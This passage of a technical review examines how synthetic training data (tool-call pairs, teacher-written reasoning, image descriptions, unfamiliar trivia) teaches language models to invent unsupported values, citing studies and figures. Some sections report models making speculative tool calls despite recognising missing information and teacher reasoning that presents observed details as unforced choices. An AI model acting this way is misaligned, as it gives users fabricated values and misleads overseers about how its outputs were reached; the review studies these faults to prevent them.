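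Huang and colleagues report more recent figures from a benchmark that includes 104 financial requests lacking a necessary value. A model gets credit only if it asks for the value without calling any function. Using their built-in function-calling formats, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 50%, Claude Sonnet 4 33%, Qwen3-235B 10% and GPT-4o 6%. A model can also lose credit by calling an unnecessary function, so a failure does not always mean that it invented a value. Neither benchmark covers the strongest models of late 2026.

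### Which checks would notice the missing date

Most pipelines for tool-call data check their pairs, but many of the checks test whether the call works. *APIGen* (2024) describes a pipeline in which a model writes requests and calls together, and the pairs then go through three checks. The first confirms that the call has the right format. The second runs the call, which is possible because all 3,673 functions in *APIGen*'s collection are executable. The third uses another language model to judge whether the call and its result fit the aim of the request.

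The flight booking passes the first two checks, since 14 May is a valid date and there are flights that day. It may also pass the third, since the user wanted to fly from Paris to Rome and the booked flight does that. To catch the problem, the judge would have to check where the date came from.

Not every pipeline tells its judge to do that. *GenesisFunc* (2026) has its judge check whether the assistant chose a suitable tool, used the correct parameter formats and gave a faithful answer. The judge must also report any errors of meaning, so a careful one might object to the date, but the prompt doesn't specifically tell it to check for this. *ToolLoop* (2026) tries to prevent the fault earlier by forbidding the generator to write requests that omit mandatory arguments. That should help, although MedSynth's conversations showed that generators do not always follow such rules.

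Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, come closer to testing whether the request supports the call. They write the call before the request because they found that the two agree better in this order. A language model then judges whether the request justifies the call and its specific values. When a request leads to several independent calls, the judge must decide whether a reader could infer every value from the request alone. A judge applying this rule would reject the flight booking. Such filters matter because 20% to 50% of the raw material at some stages failed an automatic or manual check during development.

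Their judge also checks for contradictions between the request and the call. This would catch a call for Milan when the request was for Rome, but not the date missing from the request, because a request without a date cannot contradict the one in the call.

Generated tasks can also contain invented identifiers. For example, a task might ask an airline's assistant to cancel booking QX41B when the airline's database has no such booking. *EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by first taking real rows from the database and writing the task around them. A program then queries the database again to confirm the identifiers and facts. A further check tests whether the available tools and data allow the correct response, which may be a refusal. If either check fails, the pipeline discards the task and starts again. A customer may still make a false claim, such as a membership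 level they don't have, if the task is meant to test how the assistant handles it.

The table shows what each kind of check should catch if it works as intended.

| Check | Badly formatted date | Rome requested, Milan booked | Booking not in the database | Date never mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Yes | No | No | No |
| Execution | Usually | No | Usually | No |
| Contradiction | No | Yes | No | No |
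| Database lookup | No | No | Yes | No |
| Can a reader infer every value from the input? | No | Yes | Usually | Yes |

EDGEGEN guards against the missing date differently, because it does not fix the tool call in advance. GPT-5.4 carries out each task in conversation with a simulated user and can ask for the date if it is missing. Only conversations marked as successful become training data. The output therefore comes from forward synthesis, even though the task began with a database row.

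Fine-tuning on these conversations improved average progress in all 18 combinations of six models and three benchmarks. But each benchmark had only 10 to 15 test tasks, and the study did not isolate the effect of the database checks. When people reviewed 20 of the runs marked as successful, they confirmed only 10; the others had faults such as missing task details or errors by the automatic judge.

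### Judges that look for a visible value

The last row of the table depends on a judge that can tell whether the input supports a value. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, tested seven models in this role and found a consistent bias towards values that the judge could see written out. They set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of all correct values. On one benchmark, the judges accepted correct default values 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values from the conversation. The judges could see the defaults in the function's definition, but the user had not mentioned them.

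A developer who filters training pairs with such a judge would discard many good ones. The remaining requests would state nearly every detail, including ones people normally leave out, such as that there is only one passenger.

The same bias can lead judges to accept wrong values. In a controlled test, Ma and colleagues moved the correct value into a part of a long search result that the judge did not receive, and left a wrong value where the judge could see it. Before the change, the four judges they tested scored the correct value above the wrong one between 92% and nearly 100% of the time. Afterward, they did so 40% to 49% of the time, where chance is 50%. If a user gives only the date of a return flight and the tool call uses it for the outward flight, a judge with this bias may approve the call.

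The remedy is to have a separate model read the full record without seeing the proposed value, then write down what the value should be and where it comes from. With this note in the input, the four judges scored above 98% on the controlled test. The same method could expose a missing argument, because a model given only "Book me a flight from Paris to Rome" should find no source for a date. But every call in these benchmarks had a correct answer, so the results do not show how often the model would report that a value has no source.

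### Teaching the model to ask

Even a perfect filter would not teach a model to ask for a missing date. Suppose 10,000 training pairs include 300 requests without a date, each followed by a tool call, and no pair contains a follow-up question. By the averaging argument, a perfectly trained model will invent a date for every such request. If a filter removes 270 of the 300, the remaining 30 are still all followed by a call, so the model still invents a date every time. If the filter removes all 300, the model has no examples of requests with a missing date and will rely on whatever it learned elsewhere.

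Suppose the developer keeps the 270 requests and replaces each call with a question about the date. Of the 300 requests without a date, 30 now lead to a call and 270 to a question, so the rate of invented dates falls to 10%. With m misaligned pairs and q pairs with a question as the output, the rate is m/(m + q). Filtering reduces m, but has little effect on the rate while q is zero.

Developers can generate such examples from complete pairs. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) uses a prompt to remove chosen values from a request, then add a polite question from the assistant and an answer from the user that supplies them. The original call can then follow because the conversation supports all its values. Greenstein and colleagues also withhold required values from some requests, but pair these requests with no call.

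Ross and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of training on an 8-billion-parameter model. They trained the baseline on existing tool-call data. For a second version, they added generated examples in which the right response was a tool call, a question or a refusal. They gave a third version preference training on similar examples.

| Training | Value missing: calls anyway | Value missing: asks for it | Request complete: calls | Correct calls on a separate test |
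|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing data | 69% | 27% | 97% | 62.2% |
| With questions and refusals | 27% | 71% | 88% | 57.5% |
| Preference training | 24% | 64% | 77% | 62.5% |

Both methods cut invented arguments by more than half, but the models also became less willing to call a function when they had all the information. For preference training, this drawback may be smaller than it looks, because the model was as accurate as the baseline when it wrote its own response on the separate test instead of choosing among four. Ross and colleagues also found that the four-way choice can underrate models that have learned their own wording for questions and refusals.

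The balance of examples also matters. The best ordinary fine-tuning mixture had twice as many tool calls as questions and refusals. Training on random tools paired with unrelated requests made a smaller model call tools too rarely.

Huang and colleagues compared backward and forward data directly. They criticise backward construction for producing requests that include everything the function needs, which is the opposite fault to the missing date. For example, a generator that starts from a call for Apple's share price writes "Tell me the price of Apple (AAPL)". Their forward method starts from an invented investor and a piece of financial news, and produces questions such as whether a portfolio is safe after Warren Buffett sold some shares. An assistant model then decides whether to call a tool, ask a question or answer. The table gives scores out of 100 for Qwen3-8B.

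| Training data | A call is right | No call is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1 | 52.8 |
| Backward | 64.0 | 15.0 |
| Forward, fixed choice of tools | 65.8 | 44.0 |
| Forward, tools found by search | 68.3 | 43.4 |

Backward data taught the model to call tools well but also to call them when it shouldn't. The last column combines requests with a missing value, requests that no tool can answer and requests that need no tool, so it doesn't measure how often the model invents arguments. The order of construction may not be the main cause of the difference, because the forward conversations include questions and direct answers, and a backward dataset with enough of those might have done as well.

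After training on forward data, the model still scored lower than before training on cases where no tool call was appropriate. A larger model trained on the same data made an unwarranted call in 57% of such cases, up from 42% before training. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the large share of tool calls in their data. They report that the model sometimes recognised that it needed more information but made a speculative call anyway.

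## Reasoning written by a teacher that has already seen the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can teach this by fine-tuning on outputs that contain both. Answers are plentiful, but people rarely record the reasoning that led to them. A developer can therefore give a teacher model the question and the answer and have it write the reasoning. The student model is then trained to produce the reasoning and the answer from the question alone, so its input may not support a step that the teacher wrote because it had the answer.

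### Working towards a known answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, introduced a version of this called rationalisation. They prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with a few worked examples, had it write out its reasoning for each question, and kept the reasoning whenever the answer was right. For questions it got wrong, they marked the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and asked for new reasoning, which they kept if it ended with that answer. They then removed the hints, fine-tuned the original model on all the reasoning they had kept, and repeated the process with the improved model. Without the hints, the model would have trained only on questions it could already answer.

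A hint does little harm if the question contains everything needed to reach the answer. A model given 85 as the answer to 47 + 38 still has to add the digits, and a student can follow each step from the question alone. But suppose the question is "Ana's plane landed at noon and she reached her hotel at one. Did she take the train or a taxi?" and the marked answer is the train. The model might write, "The airport has its own railway station, so Ana took the train." The question doesn't mention a station. The model added one because it leads to the marked answer. If the hint is then left out of the training pair, the pair trains a student to invent details that the question doesn't contain.

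Suppose the answer to such questions is the train half the time and a taxi the other half, and the reasoning always includes a fact that supports the answer. A perfectly trained student will claim without evidence that there is a station in half of its answers and that there is none in the other half, then draw the matching conclusion with certainty. It will be right only half the time, but every answer will look soundly argued.

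Comparing final answers cannot catch this, because a model can copy a marked answer regardless of its reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues found an extreme case when they left some hints in the training data. One question was where Billy might have waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote that people wait for flights at an airport, then gave the marked answer, "train station".

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy was 72.5% with rationalisation and 68.8% without. On school mathematics problems, the figures were 10.7% and 10.1%, but rationalised examples covered only 0.5% of the training questions. Accuracy measures only whether the final answers were correct. Crowd workers preferred the trained model's reasoning to the original model's, but Zelikman and colleagues had trained that version without rationalisation. The study therefore doesn't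 show whether the hints led to more invented facts.

### A plan for a finished story

Stories and essays have no answer key, but a finished text can serve as one. In *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, Wang, Que and colleagues (2025) collected 16,000 requests paired with good texts, including popular stories from an online forum and books out of copyright. For the books, they used GPT-4o to generate requests based on the opening paragraphs. They then reconstructed plans that could have led to the texts.

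A model first reads the request x and the text y and writes a plan z, thinking aloud as if the text did not exist yet. The prompt makes it promise not to copy the text. The system then revises the plan one segment at a time. The model proposes alternatives for each segment, and the system keeps the version that makes the finished text easiest to predict. The goal is the plan with the lowest perplexity:

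z* = argmin PPL(y | x, z), over all possible plans z.

This search favors plans that leak details from the finished answer. If the request is for a story about a lighthouse keeper, and the finished story calls her Marit, a plan containing "I'll call her Marit" scores better than one containing "I'll give her a name" because it makes the name easier to predict. The plan then supports the details in the story, but the request still doesn't support those details in the plan.

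As with the web texts, this is harmless in fiction, but the dataset also includes academic and practical writing. There, a plan could include a decision to cite a survey result that the planning model had seen only in the finished text.

Wang and colleagues used two filters, and neither compares the plan with the request. One removes plans that still contain phrases such as "wait" or "hmm" in their last tenth, because these might teach a model never to stop deliberating. The other removes plans that repeat themselves. The prompts encourage phrases like "wait" earlier in the plan to make the reasoning more flexible, but the model has already seen the story's ending when it writes "Wait, that's too straightforward."

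The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 20,000 of these plans and their texts, along with existing reasoning data on subjects such as mathematics and code. Language models scored the results out of 100. The last column averages six areas of writing.

| Model | Very long texts | Creative texts | Six areas of writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the plans and their texts | 82.9 | 73.7 | 62.7 |
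| Trained with first-draft plans | 83.2 | 84.5 | 68.0 |
| Trained with plans improved by the search | 91.3 | 87.5 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 83.1 | 87.6 | 75.7 |

The search improved all three scores, so it made the plans more useful for training. Wang and colleagues also had a model rate factual grounding, but they did not count the plan details that the requests didn't support.

*Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) extends the idea to software by reconstructing the planning, file edits and tool use behind finished code. Code often doesn't show why its developers made their decisions, so a model has to supply many of the reasons.

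A developer can also construct the question backwards without letting the answer shape the reasoning. In *When Inverse Data Outperforms*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 questions and their final answers to the model DeepSeek-R1 and had it write a reversed version of each question. For example, a question about a gas molecule's energy at a given temperature becomes one about the temperature at a given energy. DeepSeek-R1 then solved each new question from its text alone, so the reasoning came from forward synthesis.

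Training on the reversed set instead of the original raised average accuracy on three tests from 42.6% to 46.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 50.6% to 57.4% for a model twice as large. Deng and colleagues did not check for invented premises, and the gain may come from the different questions. Training on both sets together worked worse than training on the reversed set alone, and the smaller model's accuracy fell to 31.5%.

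### A description of an image the student cannot see

In *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) tried to filter leaked evidence out of a teacher's reasoning. Their team at ByteDance trained a "prompter", a language model that expands a short request, such as "an elderly couple having lunch by the sea", into a detailed description for a separate image generator. The description lists each object's colour, material and position, as well as the lighting and camera angle.

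Chen and colleagues built the training pairs from existing images. Each image's short caption served as the request, and vision models extracted the description from the image. If the man in a photograph wears a coral shirt, the description mentions the shirt, although the caption does not. They accept this gap, treating each description as one plausible way to complete the request, and want the prompter to learn what such completions usually contain. They deliberately use the same averaging that leads models to invent prices.

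The prompter is an adapted version of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model. In the first stage of training, it learned to write descriptions without reasoning. In the second, called cold start, it learned to reason from the request to the description. The unadapted Qwen3.5-397B acted as the teacher. It saw both the caption and the image, and wrote an analysis followed by a description. The prompter then trained on the caption, the analysis and the description, without the image.

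The teacher is told to write an analysis that a model could have written without seeing the image. It must start with general knowledge and the user's words, then choose the image's proportions, contents and layout. It must give its reasons before each decision and present anything the user didn't specify as one reasonable option among several. But the teacher can still read the shirt's colour off the photograph and state it as a fact.

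### How much the image reveals

Chen and colleagues measure how much a description depends on its image with Grounded Perplexity Gain (GPG), the rise in a text's likelihood when its source is revealed. A vision-language model processes the description y twice, once with the image I and once with an empty space in its place:

GPG(y, I) = Σ mₜ · [log p(yₜ | I, earlier words) − log p(yₜ | no image, earlier words)]

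The sum runs over the description's tokens yₜ, and mₜ is 1 for content and 0 for formatting. If "coral" has a probability of 0.02 without the image and 0.5 with it, the word adds ln 25, or about 3.2. A word adds nothing if the image doesn't change its probability, and it lowers the total if the image makes it less likely.

To compare ways of describing images using GPG, the researchers trained a separate image generator on each of 15 kinds of description. The generators' final training error fell almost linearly as average GPG rose (correlation −0.98). Lengthening ordinary prose captions raised GPG only from 106 to 113, while adding fields to the structured descriptions raised it from 112 to 211. The score depends on the model used to calculate it. One model could not process the position coordinates, and its scores showed the opposite relationship until the researchers converted the coordinates.

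A high GPG is good for the image generator, which receives the description as its input. For the prompter, the description is the output, and the details that only the image reveals are the ones it must invent. Including the request x in both runs would show how much the prompter has to invent:

log p(y | x, I) − log p(y | x)

If the hidden information Z is the image and the probabilities are accurate, the average of this difference over all pairs is I(Y;Z|X), the part of the loss that no student can remove. Chen and colleagues calculated GPG on the descriptions without the request, and did not apply it to the teacher's reasoning. GPG would not be enough to filter that reasoning, because "I'll choose a coral shirt" and "The shirt is coral" can both become more likely when the image is visible, but only the second reads as an observation.

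### What the auditors reject

To filter the reasoning, Chen and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro as an auditor, with five separate checks:

- whether the image matches the request
- whether the analysis introduces new details properly or lists them as if read off a photograph
- whether it gives a reason for each specific detail it imagines
- whether it makes decisions first and justifies them afterwards
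- whether each part of the analysis contains only what belongs there

An example passed if the image fully matched the request and no other check found a major fault.

The fourth check looks for "reverse rationalization", in which an analysis makes a decision first and justifies it afterward. In one example from the auditor's instructions, an analysis announces warm evening light "because" of something, though neither the request nor its context called for such light. In another, the analysis picks the image's proportions before considering how much space the scene needs. The check exempts position coordinates and decisions the user already made. One to three late justifications count as a minor fault. The fault is major if most decisions come before their reasons or if the reasons never really support them.

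But the order of the sentences is weak evidence of how the teacher reached a decision. The teacher could see the coral shirt and write, "A seaside lunch calls for a warm colour, so the shirt is coral." This puts the reason before the choice, as required, even though the colour came from the photograph. The checks also conflict. A sentence that picks a coral shirt and then explains that a warm tone suits the scene is acceptable under the instructions for the second check, but might be penalised under the fourth.

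According to the instructions for the third check, if details appear without reasons, "the student learns to assert random specifics without justification", which Chen and colleagues call a hallucination behaviour. The averaging argument supports this warning.

The teacher often broke its instructions. Of 172,208 examples, only 58,907 passed the checks, and the researchers kept 50,182 of these after removing repeated requests. The third check found a major fault in 71.9% of the rejected examples, or about 47% of all examples. These figures depend on Gemini's judgement.

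Chen and colleagues did not test the warning, because they never trained a prompter on unfiltered reasoning for comparison. After the cold start, the generated images' score for structure rose from 6.27 to 6.75 out of 10, while their score for matching the request fell slightly, from 8.47 to 8.36. Neither score measures unsupported claims in the reasoning.

In the last stage of training, the prompter wrote its own reasoning and description, and the image generator drew the result. Gemini compared each drawing with the request and accepted attempts that scored at least 6 out of 10 for structure, match and visual quality. For each accepted attempt, a teacher that was given a real image for the same request computed its own probabilities for each next word in the prompter's text, and the prompter learned to match them.

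As in Hossain and colleagues' proof, the student can learn only an average of the teacher's preferences, which is useful for shirt colours. But the five checks did not cover this stage, so a teacher that preferred to report what it saw could have trained the student to do the same. The stage raised the structure score to 7.60 and the match score to 9.05.

### Permission to invent

Someone who asks for an image of a couple at lunch wants the system to choose the couple's clothes. A consistency check that rejected every detail the request doesn't support would reject every useful description. The instructions therefore allow the auditor to accept added details if the analysis presents them as choices or connects them to general knowledge or the setting. The auditor has to distinguish these from details the analysis falsely claims the request supports, as the following examples for the seaside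 lunch show.

| Sentence in the reasoning | What it claims | Suitable for a student without the image? |
|---|---|---|
| "They're having lunch, so I'll put a table between them." | An inference from the request | Yes |
| "I'll give the man a coral shirt to brighten the scene." | A choice | Yes |
| "The man is wearing a coral shirt." | An observation | No |
| "Men always wear coral at the seaside." | A general fact, which is false | No |

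The last three sentences all lead to a coral shirt in the final description, so a reviewer has to read the reasoning to tell them apart. The second may misrepresent how the teacher got the colour, since the teacher could have copied it from the photograph. But it can be accurate when the student writes it, because a student without the image has to choose a colour. Rewording an observation as a choice can therefore fix the training pair and keep the detail.

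The third check may be too strict, though. A designer doesn't need a reason to draw six balloons instead of five, and a student that must always give a reason could learn to make them up. The student could instead write "I'll draw six, though five would do", which makes no false claim.

The user's request also limits what the model may invent. If someone wants a poster of last year's rainfall in Bergen, made-up figures would mislead readers even if the model called them a design choice in its reasoning. None of the five checks has a stricter rule for such requests. The system removes the reasoning before it passes the description to the image generator, so people looking at the poster would never see that caveat.

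### When invented words become evidence

Ortega and colleagues' theory, which explained why a model that invents "cheap" continues as if the restaurant were cheap, also helps separate permitted inventions from harmful ones. Let θ be a fact that the expert knows and the model does not, and let a be an action, such as writing a word. When the expert acts, a is evidence about θ, and an observer should update to P(θ|a). When the model acts without knowing θ, a is not evidence about θ, so the probability should stay at P(θ), which the paper writes as P(θ|do(a)) = P(θ). A model that has only learned to predict the expert's next action treats both cases alike.

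Their simulation with five slot machines shows how strong this effect can be. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The imitator starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best. If it plays machine 3 and wins nothing, it should lower the chance that machine 3 is the best to about 8%. But if it treats its own choice as the expert's, it raises that chance to 33%, because an expert is six times as likely to pick a machine if it is the best, while a loss is only three times as likely if it isn't. Two of three such imitators settled on a wrong machine within 20 rounds. Three others that did not treat their own choices as evidence all ended up mostly playing the best one.

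A student trained on the questions about Ana likewise invents a station and treats it as evidence for the train. Asking it the same question several times could reveal that the station is a guess, since the station would differ between answers.

Ortega and colleagues note that the effect fades when the input reveals the hidden fact. The question about Billy is consistent with this, because the model's answer did not follow its own argument for the airport when the marked answer was visible. Without the mark, its answer would have depended mainly on the text it had already written.

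They also note that the direction of cause matters. If the model's action determines a fact, the model is right to treat that fact as settled. A novelist or an image designer is in this position. Once the prompter has given the man a coral shirt, the shirt is coral, and the rest of the description should agree. Writing that an airport has a station, however, does not make it true. An invention is therefore safe to build on if writing it down makes it true, as it does for a character's name but not for a drug dose or a rainfall figure.

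There is limited evidence that the theory holds for text. Ortega and colleagues illustrate it with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food assistant keeps saying that cheeseburgers are on the menu after the customer has told it that the menu has tacos instead. Sadi and colleagues' experiment fits the theory only partly. Swapping one wrong fact for another reduced later errors, whereas the theory predicts a new set of errors matching the new wrong fact. However, the chat models in that experiment were not simply imitating a better-informed writer.

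Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act and having the expert show what it would have done at each point. They describe learning from a fixed collection of expert texts alone as an open problem, because such a collection contains no responses to the model's own mistakes. The last stage of Chen and colleagues' training comes close to the proposed remedy, since a teacher that has the image responds to words the student wrote. But the teacher's probabilities also depend on those words. If the student has written that the photograph shows a coral shirt, the teacher may continue from there, even when the shirt in the real image is blue.

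## Details the model cannot see and facts it does not know

The prompter in Chen and colleagues' system had to invent a shirt colour because it never received the photograph. A similar problem can arise when a model receives the photograph but cannot make out the colour in its training answer, or when a model that answers from memory is trained on an answer containing a fact it never learned. These training pairs look correct to a reviewer who can see the shirt or look up the fact, but they train the model to guess.

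### A writer that saw no image

LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, learned from 158,000 examples written by a text-only version of GPT-4. For each photograph, GPT-4 received only captions and a list of objects with their positions, but it wrote descriptions and conversations as if it could see the scene. The developers then paired its text with the photograph.

In *HalluciDoctor*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how well the text fitted the images. They found that 28.1% of sentences mentioned an object that was not there, 36.0% gave a wrong relation between objects, and 33.7% gave a wrong attribute, such as a colour or size. In one example, the text described people as having gathered to fly kites when they were sitting and watching. An object detector and an image-matching model supplied the reference labels, so the figures include those models' mistakes.

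Yu and colleagues cleaned the data without human labels by relying on the fact that different models tend to invent different things. A parser splits each description into objects, attributes and relations. ChatGPT writes a question about each one, and several vision-language models answer it from the image. Another model scores how well each answer agrees with the description. If a phrase's average score is below 0.5, ChatGPT deletes it and smooths the sentence.

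Suppose a description puts a bird near the top of the picture, and three answers get scores of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.20 for how well they agree with it. The average is 0.42, so the bird is removed from the description. A question can weaken this check by assuming the detail it should test, as "Where is the man fishing?" assumes that a man is fishing. The check also fails if all the models make the same mistake.

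Cleaning reduced all three kinds of error. Afterwards, 8.3% of sentences mentioned a nonexistent object, 20.7% contained a wrong relation and 17.1% contained a wrong attribute. The descriptions became only about 9% shorter. Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl and had them describe 500 new images. The table gives the percentage of sentences with each kind of error.

| Training data | MiniGPT-4: objects | MiniGPT-4: relations | MiniGPT-4: attributes | mPLUG-Owl: objects | mPLUG-Owl: relations | mPLUG-Owl: attributes |
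|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.0 | 34.8 | 26.3 | 32.6 | 32.0 | 29.1 |
| Cleaned | 19.6 | 20.5 | 21.9 | 22.2 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
| Cleaned, plus edited images | 16.6 | 17.1 | 20.3 | 19.3 | 17.6 | 16.5 |

Even correct descriptions can teach a model to mention objects that are not in the image. Cars often appear on roads, so a model can learn to mention a car whenever an image shows a road. To counter this, the researchers pasted objects into scenes where they seldom occur and added a sentence naming each one, which trains the model to rely on the object itself instead of its surroundings.

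After training on the cleaned data, both models still mentioned a nonexistent object in about a fifth of their sentences, more than twice the rate in the training descriptions. This comparison is rough because the two rates came from different images and reference labels, but T5 showed a similar gap after training on FaithDial's edited conversations.

A stricter check would not have closed the gap. When Yu and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, the average hallucination rate fell only from 13.8% to 13.6%, while the score on a general test of visual ability fell from 1,207 to 739, below the 1,149 scored without any cleaning. They suggest that the strict threshold deleted almost everything, including what was true.

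### Details too small to see

A description can also be accurate but include details the model cannot see. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) present LLaVA-1.5, a later version of LLaVA, and report that it hallucinated significantly less in detailed descriptions when they raised its input resolution from the standard 336 by 336 pixels to 448 by 448. They did this by cutting each image into tiles and processing the tiles separately.

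They conclude that a model may tolerate a few errors in its training descriptions, but that it "learns to hallucinate" if enough descriptions contain details finer than it can discern.

For example, a number plate 40 pixels wide in a photograph 2,000 pixels wide shrinks to about 7 pixels at the standard resolution. A person who sees the original can check the plate number given in the description, but the model cannot read it. In the averaging argument, the number belongs to z, the hidden information, even though it is in the photograph. Raising the resolution moves some details from z into the input, much as adding a price to a restaurant record does. This plate would still be only 9 pixels wide at the higher resolution, so the description would have to omit its number.

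The evidence for this account is limited. Liu and colleagues give no figure for the reduction. On POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if particular objects are in an image, the higher resolution raised the larger model's scores by at most half a point, although POPE does not test long descriptions. Sharper images also help a model when it is in use, regardless of its training. Researchers could separate this effect from the effect on training by training at one resolution and testing at the other.

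LLaVA-1.5 can partly recognise when an image lacks the answer. One test uses questions that visually impaired people asked about photographs. When the prompt told the model to reply "Unanswerable" if it had too little information, it did so for 67.8% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 11.1% without that instruction.

### Inventing objects in familiar images

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had LLaVA-1.5 write new descriptions of images from its own training data. The training descriptions contained almost no hallucinations, but the model's new ones contained many. Neither false training descriptions nor tiny details easily explain this result.

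"Almost none" is hard to reconcile with the 28.1% that Yu and colleagues measured, probably on many of the same descriptions, but the difference may come from the measures. Li and colleagues counted only objects, and their measure normally compares a description with the objects that people have marked in the image. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions from lists of such objects, so the objects it mentioned would nearly always match, though the descriptions could still contain wrong relations and attributes. Even so, by the same measure, invented objects were much more common in the model's output than in its training descriptions.

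In another test, the researchers covered one object in each of 500 training images with a black patch and asked models whether the object was there. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered "yes" for 95.4% of the original images, but also answered "yes" for 51% of the covered ones. Larger models did not always do better. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL correctly answered "no" for 64.2% of the covered images, compared with 94.2% for the 2-billion-parameter version.

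Some of these errors may be reasonable inferences, since a black patch at the end of a lead suggests a dog. But LLaVA-1.5 scored higher when the researchers repeated the test with images it had not been trained on, which suggests that training on the original images caused some of the errors.

Li and colleagues attribute the errors to training bias, meaning false patterns that the model learns from its data. For one image of a remote control, a bed and a person, the model scored "TV" and "laptop", which were both absent, higher than other absent objects that appear less often in such scenes. Accurate descriptions can teach a model to make this error. If most descriptions that mention a remote control also mention a television, and the televisions are in the images, mentioning one is a good guess for a model that does not make full use of the image.

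To find where the bias arises, the researchers trained simple classifiers to detect a dog from LLaVA-1.5's internal states. These classifiers were right for about 95% or more of the covered images, while the model's own answers were right for 80.8%. The researchers therefore attribute the bias to the output layer, which turns the last internal state into word probabilities. But they tested only dogs and one model. The classifiers also averaged internal states from many positions, while the output layer receives only the last one, so the information could have been lost before it reached the output layer.

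In Liu and colleagues' account, the model cannot see the detail, while in this one it registers the object but does not use that information. Both may be right about different cases, because the covered objects took up 5% to 25% of the image, so they were not tiny.

Li and colleagues' remedy, Obliviate, retrains only the output layer. It collects passages in which the model invents objects when describing its training images, lowers the probability of those passages, and continues ordinary training on the original descriptions. For LLaVA-1.5, the share of correct answers on covered images rose from 49.0% to 84.2%. We calculate from the published scores that correct answers on the original images fell from 95.4% to 82.0%, so part of the gain came from saying "no" more often. In a separate test, the share of written descriptions with an invented object fell from 46.7% to 34.7%.

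### Facts the model never learned

When a model answers from memory, its input doesn't contain the answer, so its only possible basis for the answer is what it learned in pre-training. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues therefore sorted questions by what Google's PaLM 2-S model had already learned.

They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded its most likely answer and 16 sampled answers, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then fine-tuned separate copies of the model on equal numbers of questions from each category. The last two columns show the percentage of all test questions each copy answered correctly when training stopped at its best point (usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data) and after 50 passes.

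| Category | The model's answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions | Best point | 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Likeliest answer always right | 24% | 40.5 | 40.0 |
| Maybe known | Likeliest answer sometimes right | 23% | 43.6 | 43.2 |
| Weakly known | Only sampled answers sometimes right | 17% | 39.2 | 35.4 |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% | 37.5 | 25.8 |

Every training answer was correct, yet training for a long time on unknown facts made the model forget or misuse facts it had known. Its accuracy on highly known test questions was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Training on the best-known facts also fell short of the best result, because the model did worse on questions it could answer only sometimes.

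The researchers also mixed known and unknown questions in different proportions. The model learned the unknown answers much more slowly, so stopping early avoided most of the harm. Removing the unknown questions made little difference at that point but helped a great deal after 50 passes. Across the mixtures, accuracy followed a simple formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

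If half the training questions are unknown, the formula predicts that learning all of them lowers accuracy by 4.15 percentage points. In the run with that mixture, accuracy fell by 4.2 points between the best stopping point and the end. Learning unknown answers about one kind of question, such as where places are, could also increase errors on other kinds, such as who founded a company.

The averaging argument explains why a model guesses when it lacks a fact, but not why it starts to get facts wrong that it already knew. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge does not support. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites the more specific finding that the words of a newly learned answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned to answer "Hubbard County"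 to one question might give that answer to others.

### Saying "I don't know" to the right questions

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, the model trained this way answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The model trained on the original answers attempted every question and got 43.0% right. With the replacement, the accuracy of attempted answers no longer fell as training continued.

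Such replies work only if they are paired with questions unfamiliar to the model. Kang and colleagues, who had shown that models base their guesses on the answers to unfamiliar training questions, tested this on trivia with Llama 2 7B. A model trained on the true answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" increasingly gave that reply instead. A third model, trained with the same number of "I don't know" replies assigned to questions at random, was no more likely to decline an unfamiliar question than a familiar one.

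Relabeling is harder for a biography, which should keep the facts the model knows and omit the rest. Kang and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, which trains a model to write texts that score higher. Each true fact added 2 points and each false one subtracted 3. Checking every fact during training was too slow, so they used a second model, called the reward model, to estimate the score.

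The reward model can have the same fault as the model that writes the text. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on texts by GPT-3.5, a more knowledgeable model. The training data often gave high scores to claims the reward model could not check, so it learned to score unfamiliar claims highly. They trained another on texts by Llama 2 itself, in which unfamiliar claims were usually false, and it became more cautious. On average, 47% of the facts in a biography were true after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 53% with the first reward model and 64% with the second. For plots of films and books, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%.

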